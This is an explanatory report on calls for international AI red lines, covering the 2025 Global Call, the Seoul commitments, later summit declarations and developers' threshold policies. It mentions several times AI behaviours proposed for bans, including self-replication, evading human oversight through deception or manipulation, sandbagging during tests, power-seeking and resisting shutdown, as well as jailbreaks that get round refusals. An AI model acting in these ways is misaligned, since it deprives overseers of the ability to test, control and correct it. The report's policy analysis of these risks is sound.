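# How governments and AI developers have responded to calls for international AI red lines

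## What governments were asked to agree to, and what counts as an answer

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on how people may use it, that holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of government and campaign groups have asked states to agree on such limits. Their best-known request, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of 22 September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and some had proposed a new international body to oversee it. None of these texts was a binding agreement prohibiting specific uses or behaviours of AI, and governments and companies still disagreed about whether such an agreement was worth having.

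### Red lines, thresholds and safeguards

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, divides red lines into limits on use and limits on behaviour. A ban on AI mass surveillance in public places is a limit on use. It applies to the police force or company that wants to run the system, which may well be capable of the surveillance. A limit on behaviour applies to the developer, who must build the system so that it will not do the prohibited thing even when a user orders it to. Self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, is a common candidate. The World Economic Forum (2025) included it in a list of possible behavioural red lines, but warned that listing it was not an endorsement.

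A threshold, by contrast, is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has to add safeguards before going on. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, restricting who gets access, monitoring use and protecting the model's files against theft. The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this wording, a company that reaches a threshold can continue if it adequately mitigates the risks.

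One red line that the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign offers as an example would forbid anyone to deploy a system that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction. Under that rule, no one could deploy a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, even if it would also speed up vaccine research. Under a threshold, the developer could test the same model, find that it gives this kind of help, add filters on biology questions and checks on customers, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and release it.

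Red lines are harder to distinguish from thresholds when they concern behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines* gives the example of requiring that systems refuse, by design, every request for help with a biological weapon. A model that has the knowledge and never gives it out would comply, and its refusal training might be identical to a safeguard under a threshold policy. The red line differs in its burden of proof, because the developer would have to show before release, with high confidence, that the model will refuse everyone, including people who search for "jailbreaks", wordings that get round the refusals. A developer that cannot show this would have to rework the model. The post acknowledges that developers "probably" cannot show it for many current language models. A strict red line would therefore keep many of them off the market, which is a major drawback and probably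 one reason developers prefer thresholds. The post defends the requirement by comparing it with nuclear power, where an operator must prove a very low probability of failure before starting a plant, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that safe.

Either kind of rule needs a boundary that someone can test. Developers use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for help that would make a real difference to a weapon-maker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the phrase identifies the right concern but gives no quantity that a regulator could enforce consistently. *AI governance through global red lines* proposes starting with one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly is not, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is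 much harder to define this way, because a system that asks for more computing time to finish a harmless task may or may not be seeking power.

People in this debate use "red line" loosely. The campaigners treat companies' thresholds as early red lines, and cite OpenAI's commitment to halt development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Jackson and colleagues apply the term to California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to assess the risks of events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish how they will reduce those risks. On a strict reading, both are thresholds, because work may continue once the safeguards are in place. The European Union's AI Act contains red lines in the strict sense, because it bans certain practices outright, including social scoring of citizens.

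### From a pledge to a treaty

The force of a limit also depends on the kind of document it appears in. The weakest kind is a pledge, a promise a company or government makes about its own conduct. A company that breaks its pledge may lose trust or customers, but it can also rewrite the pledge.

A political declaration is a text that several governments sign without taking on legal duties. The most recent large one on frontier AI is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The leaders of nine states, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed it together with nine companies on 9 November 2026. The developers promised ways to shut down models within their control, including during training, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration contains no list of prohibitions, and a signatory that ignores it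 faces only criticism. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué set neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

A UN General Assembly resolution has a wider reach because every member state has a vote, but on matters like this it is only a recommendation. The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which the red-lines campaigners cite as a precedent, is one example. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is also not binding. It calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance with AI, and 193 states adopted it, but each state decides what to do about it at home. Only the UN Security Council can impose duties on all members, and the United States and China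 can each veto its resolutions.

National law binds people and companies directly and is backed by penalties. A legislature can set conditions for developers that work or sell in its territory, but it has little control over a model that a company trains and uses elsewhere. EU law has the same strength and weakness across a larger market.

A "binding agreement" is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and they usually have to pass domestic laws before its rules apply to companies. The Council of Europe already has one on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it is technology-neutral, so it sets no red line specific to frontier models.

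The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 as proof that a treaty can come about without the great powers. Coalitions of smaller states and civil society pushed both through while the largest military powers stayed out. But neither treaty binds the states that stayed out, and in AI the absence of the two leading countries would matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for the campaign's purposes because it came with verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

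### The request of September 2025

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the high-level UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to ensure that the lines were operational and had robust enforcement mechanisms. The launch statement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), describes these red lines as prohibitions on specific uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow anywhere. More than 200 individuals, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations had signed by the launch; the campaign later counted over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red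 lines’ on AI* reported that week that senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but the three companies' chief executives had not.

The signatories did not say which red lines they wanted. The organisers, two non-profits (the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society) and a research centre at Berkeley, left the choice to governments, saying that scientists and diplomats would have to negotiate the definitions. They did publish examples, from nuclear launch decisions to AI systems that nobody can switch off. An earlier statement, by a group of Chinese and Western scientists in 2024, went further and called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging", where a system hides its abilities during a test. Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about surveillance or weapons,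 but it also let governments welcome the idea without accepting any prohibition.

How much the Call demanded by its deadline is debatable. Its text refers only to an "international agreement". *AI governance through global red lines*, which supports the campaign, describes this as an "international political agreement", which is less than a treaty and could be a joint declaration. The campaign's suggested timetable also suggests that something short of a treaty would be enough. It proposed that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement opening talks on a binding treaty. However, the launch statement also warns of the dangers of going without "binding international rules", and it is hard to see how a non-binding text could bring robust enforcement.

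Governments' responses can therefore be judged by two tests. To pass the lower one, states would have to jointly name some things AI must never do and start negotiating over them. The higher test requires a binding agreement with a way to enforce it. The Paris Declaration passes neither test, and neither does the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries signed a week later. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the San Francisco Declaration is about protecting AI technology, supply chains and infrastructure, which is different from limiting AI itself.

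### Who should set the limits

Governments and companies have given five broad answers, which differ mostly on who should decide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set their own limits in threshold policies, which set out dangerous levels of capability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The United States government wants no global limits. Days after the Call appeared, the Trump administration told the Security Council that it rejected any global governance of AI by international bodies.

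China wants states to agree on limits through the UN. Its representative said in the same Security Council debate that it was essential for AI to remain under human control, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Call's two lead organisers. UN officials also favour that route, including the human rights chief, Volker Türk, who asked for common safety limits and independent verification in September 2026, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

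The European Union has relied mainly on its AI Act, and the United Kingdom on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Some campaigners also prefer domestic measures to a new international agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch argued that a global deal would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that Brussels and Washington could already enforce their existing laws.

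Finland and Norway lead the governments that want a new international institution. Their appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), launched with 22 signatories. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the appeal creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for action to later negotiation.

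Many of the same people and companies appear under more than one answer. Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission enforces the AI Act, signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November 2026 that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement named after Manchester, with independent evaluation of models and a guarantee that humans can intervene. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes the aim as agreeing limits on acceptable risk without halting development. That sounds closer to a shared threshold than to a red line, and it is still only a proposal.

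### Main dates

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: In Seoul, governments and companies promise to define thresholds for severe AI risks.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe's convention on AI opens for signature.
- November 2024: The American and Chinese presidents agree that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.
- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines begins, with a deadline of the end of 2026.
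- 24 September 2025: The United States rejects global governance of AI at the UN Security Council.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, where the campaigners had hoped for a first set of red lines.
- July 2026: Geneva session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway publish their call for control of frontier AI models.
- 9 November 2026: Nine states and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
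- 30 November 2026: Burnham announces Britain's plan for an agreement through the G20.
- 31 December 2026: The Global Call's deadline.

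## What governments and companies promised at Seoul in 2024

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit, the second in the series that began at Bletchley Park, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the hosts announced that 16 companies had agreed to set their own thresholds and to publish what they would do on reaching them. On the second day, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union said that they planned to identify thresholds too. The target date for both voluntary promises was the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

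On paper, the companies' promise complemented the governments'. The companies agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement their home governments were party to. If governments had agreed on a level of risk that no model may exceed, the companies would already have accepted that their own limits should follow it.

### What the companies agreed to do

The companies' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses in the copy held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. The first four set out a procedure.

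Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside testers and the company's home government "as appropriate", which lets the company decide whether to take those results into account.

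Under Clause II, each company sets its own thresholds, explains how it chose them, gives examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close its models are to breaching the thresholds. Trusted outsiders, including the home government where appropriate, give input on the definitions but cannot veto them. A company may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model operates, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it. The clause does not require a threshold for any particular danger, so one company could include cyberattacks while another leaves them out.

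Clause III requires the company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. Examples include changing how the model behaves and protecting its unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Under Clause IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue developing and deploying it only if the company judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the closest the company text comes to a red line, and it is stronger than a ban on release because it also covers development. But the company itself picks the threshold, tests the model, chooses the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk, and no outsider has to agree before it continues.

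The companies also used "threshold" in two slightly different ways. In clause II, a model can reach a threshold and still be acceptable if the safeguards are adequate. In clause IV, the risk must stay below the threshold once the safeguards are in place. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent has reached the threshold in the clause II sense, but if the developer's filters block nearly all such requests, the developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold in the clause IV sense. An outside evaluator can test the model's knowledge of chemistry fairly directly, but checking the developer's conclusion is much harder because it depends on guesses about who will attack the filters and how long the filters will hold.

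The other four clauses support the first four. Companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out the procedure (clause V) and to assign staff and resources to it (clause VI). They also promised to be open about how they were implementing it (clause VII), except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. If they could not publish details, they were to share them with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under clause VIII, each company is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its models and its conduct, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

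The commitments have two further weaknesses. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed if they published the changes and their reasons, so a company whose next model is about to cross a threshold can openly move the threshold. The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model can therefore fall outside the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

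Little in the commitments was new to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had already adopted safety frameworks, which the commitments drew on, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The other companies had to start from scratch, but they could use those frameworks as models.

Experts who welcomed the commitments did not think they were enough. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the summit's scientific report, and Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that regulation and an international agreement on red lines were needed as well. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were sufficient, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak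 for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary commitments. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's institute that access.

### What governments said they would do

The ministers made their promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and India, as well as countries with much smaller AI industries, such as Kenya, Rwanda and Chile.

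The ministers named two groups of capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. This does not cover governments that use AI in their own weapons programmes, although the ministers did reaffirm the existing conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The second is an AI system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by getting around safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers did not name cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

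This list overlaps a lot with what scientists and campaigners later asked governments to prohibit. More than a year before the Global Call, twenty-seven governments agreed in writing that self-replication and help with biological weapons might be severe risks, but they did not agree to forbid either. On evading oversight, they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misuse and misalignment, but in the same sentence noted the importance of gathering more data.

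Near the end of their statement, ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could produce such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Even if they had met that goal, governments would still have had to agree on the proposals. The ministers used firmer language about the summit's scientific report, writing that they "resolve to work together" on future editions. They gave no institution the job of drafting the thresholds, though their AI safety institutes were to share evaluation data and help establish testing guidelines.

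The companies were to identify the point at which risk becomes intolerable, and clause IV sets out what they should do if it is reached. The ministers were looking for the point at which risk becomes severe, but attached no consequence to reaching it. If they had agreed that a certain degree of help with a biological weapon posed a severe risk, they would still have had to decide whether a developer should add safeguards, ask permission or stop.

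Press coverage made the plan sound more definite. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described the thresholds as points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, which is closer to the companies' wording than to the ministers'. The UK government was more careful in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that nations had signed up to "developing proposals".

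### China's position

China's government signed none of the state documents from Seoul. Ten other states and the European Union agreed to the leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) and its annex on 21 May. The Ministerial Statement lists 27 states but not China, although Chinese officials took part in the discussions, according to the consultancy Access Partnership.

China's absence from the first intergovernmental plan for AI thresholds was a step back from Bletchley six months earlier, where it had endorsed the final declaration alongside the United States. Ritchie and colleagues recount that before Bletchley, the British prime minister's team resisted members of their own party who did not want China invited, because the team believed an agreement without China would mean far less. After Seoul, China did not rule out taking part in future summits, and it signed the statement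 at the next one.

Three Chinese companies have signed the company commitments. The start-up Zhipu AI was among the original 16 signatories. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the British government added more organisations to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20. A company's signature does not commit its government. Companies also undertook to align only with agreements that their own governments had joined, so the three Chinese signatories would not have been expected to align with a threshold agreed by the 27 Seoul states, which did not include China.

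### Paris and New Delhi

The governments' proposals were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's final statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) contains no thresholds and does not define a severe risk. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not renew the plan to develop proposals, set a new date for it or say what had happened to it. Their six priorities were mostly about wider access to AI, open and ethical systems, competition, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. In the paragraph on trust and safety, the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

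Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the 2025 Paris summit statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that China signed but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical detail, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, are missing from the list of 58, but HRD counted 64 signatories, so a few may have joined late. The absence of the United States and the United Kingdom mattered most for thresholds, because Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and most of the companies that would have had to respect the thresholds were American.

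All three governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) first reported 88 countries and organisations. The official list of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Of the 27 states that signed the Seoul statement, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it.

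To achieve this near-reunion, the participants accepted a declaration that covers dangerous capabilities even less than before. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "threshold", while "voluntary" appears ten times. In a short passage on secure and trusted AI, the participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also acknowledged the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared testing tools and benchmarks that countries can choose whether to use.

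| State text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Plan to identify them, with proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | None; notes earlier voluntary commitments |
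| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN fund | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |

One smaller item from Seoul did carry over to New Delhi. The ministers at Seoul had written that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and at New Delhi organisations and governments voluntarily committed to building datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This may well make models more reliable for many users, but it does not help anyone decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

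Officials may have exchanged drafts on thresholds in private, but neither summit's final text contains or refers to one. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) wrote in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had set out to find. Most existing thresholds for cyberattacks were in companies' own frameworks.

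### The half of the bargain that produced documents

By contrast, most of the companies that signed did eventually publish a framework, though several had not done so by late 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These documents are the main written result of the Seoul promises on thresholds, but they do not set a common standard because each company wrote its own.

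The cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected varied widely. Amazon and OpenAI both had a level called "critical". Amazon's began where a model could help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's required much more, such as a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For Magic, one sign of danger was a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta started from harms such as large-scale automated fraud and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful cyber requests and had not yet set a cyber threshold, while Cohere and Naver acknowledged the danger without specifying a threshold.

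Some of this variety is useful, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure the risk. But the same model could exceed Amazon's critical level and fall short of OpenAI's, and governments had not agreed on a level of their own for judging which company was right.

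## The case for limits set by developers

The governments at Seoul did not go on to publish their own thresholds, so the most detailed ones are in developers' threshold policies. Developers argue that they are best placed to set such limits for now, and that governments can turn the ones that work into law. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published their first policies in 2023, also say that one company's limits are not enough if its competitors ignore them.

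### How a threshold policy works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual steps. But the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI starts by choosing which dangers to track. There must be a plausible way for a model to cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must go beyond what was possible with the tools of about 2021, for instance in its scale, its cost or who could cause it, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It removed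 persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It studies self-replication and sandbagging, two of the behaviours that scientists wanted governments to ban in 2024, as "research categories" but has not set thresholds for them.

OpenAI then defines two levels of capability in each area, High and Critical, at which the danger becomes serious. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the help goes beyond what the tools available in 2021 could have given them, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not count. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering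 or synthesis cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Words like "reasonably" and "relevant" require judgement, so two honest testers could disagree about the same model.

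The third step is testing. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. It starts with automated tests, which in biology cover five stages of making a weapon, from forming the idea and acquiring materials to releasing the agent. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

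The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by weighing all the evidence rather than relying on any one test score. It took some weeks to reach a firm conclusion about the model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that it had.

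Fourth, the company matches safeguards to the model's level. A model at the High level needs them before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard against each, and decide how to measure whether it works. To stop someone from building a weapon, they might rely on refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring that catches users before they do much harm, or access limited to vetted customers.

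The Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For major releases, the last step is to publish what OpenAI tested, what it found and why it went ahead. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information, for instance to protect its intellectual property.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is less prescriptive. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems in a position to commit dangerous sabotage, and the automation of research. It has none for cyberattacks. A system reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them,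 "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice make a nerve agent but not spread it would reach OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold, or which safeguards a future model will need. It says it cannot yet be that specific and has found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause the harm in question. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses its models and explains whether their benefits justify the remaining risk.

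Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows much the same sequence as OpenAI's. It calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and includes early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches one. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 that uses the campaigners' term "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. A model below both can be used routinely. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Despite the name, these red lines work like other thresholds, since the developer measures the risk and responds to the result.

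### The argument for letting developers go first

Developers know their own models best. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that releasing models in stages had "enabled us to proactively improve our technical and procedural safety infrastructure". A developer can test a model with its refusals switched off, months before anyone outside sees it, and can watch how people try to misuse it after release. Diplomats negotiating a treaty can do neither. This is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people an engineered epidemic would harm are neither their staff nor their customers.

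Company limits can also change quickly. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that rules for such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and extended the interval to six months in October 2024. If governments had written the shorter interval into a treaty, they might have needed years to correct it. They could avoid some of this delay by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to amend.

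A third argument is that safeguards preserve the benefits of a capable model. OpenAI says that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Trusted users can get exemptions, so a vaccine researcher could receive help that the same model would refuse to give users without one.

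This argument depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic expects its own to hold but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Supporters of a strict red line would not let a developer release a model without that guarantee. Developers would reply that no one can prove a safeguard will withstand every future attack, so waiting for proof would mean giving up the medical and scientific uses too. Which position someone takes depends heavily on how bad they expect a single failure to be, which is probably why the disagreement is sharpest over biology.

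The best-supported argument is that company practice can become law. Anthropic says it always intended its policy as an example for others to draw on, and to some extent they have. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, credits the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The law now influences company practice too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

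### Why developers also want rules for everyone

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The company changed its approach in February 2026, describing the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the cautious one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic had not yet faced this situation, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

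Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two can differ a good deal. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past. It thinks this would probably require security around the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. For its own models, Anthropic promises only to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons to a wider range of requests, and to work with policymakers on early detection.

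Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. An outside rule would matter most if a careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic has not firmly promised to wait in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

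OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first determine that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A competitor's behaviour can therefore lower OpenAI's standards, though these conditions limit how far.

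Both companies want outsiders to close this gap. Anthropic asks for common regulation rather than a list of prohibited behaviours. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. If this is done through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

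OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear power companies make, though OpenAI acknowledged that developers cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

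Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back without a common rule, but how much a delay hurts the company also matters. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable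 models in September "at a real competitive cost".

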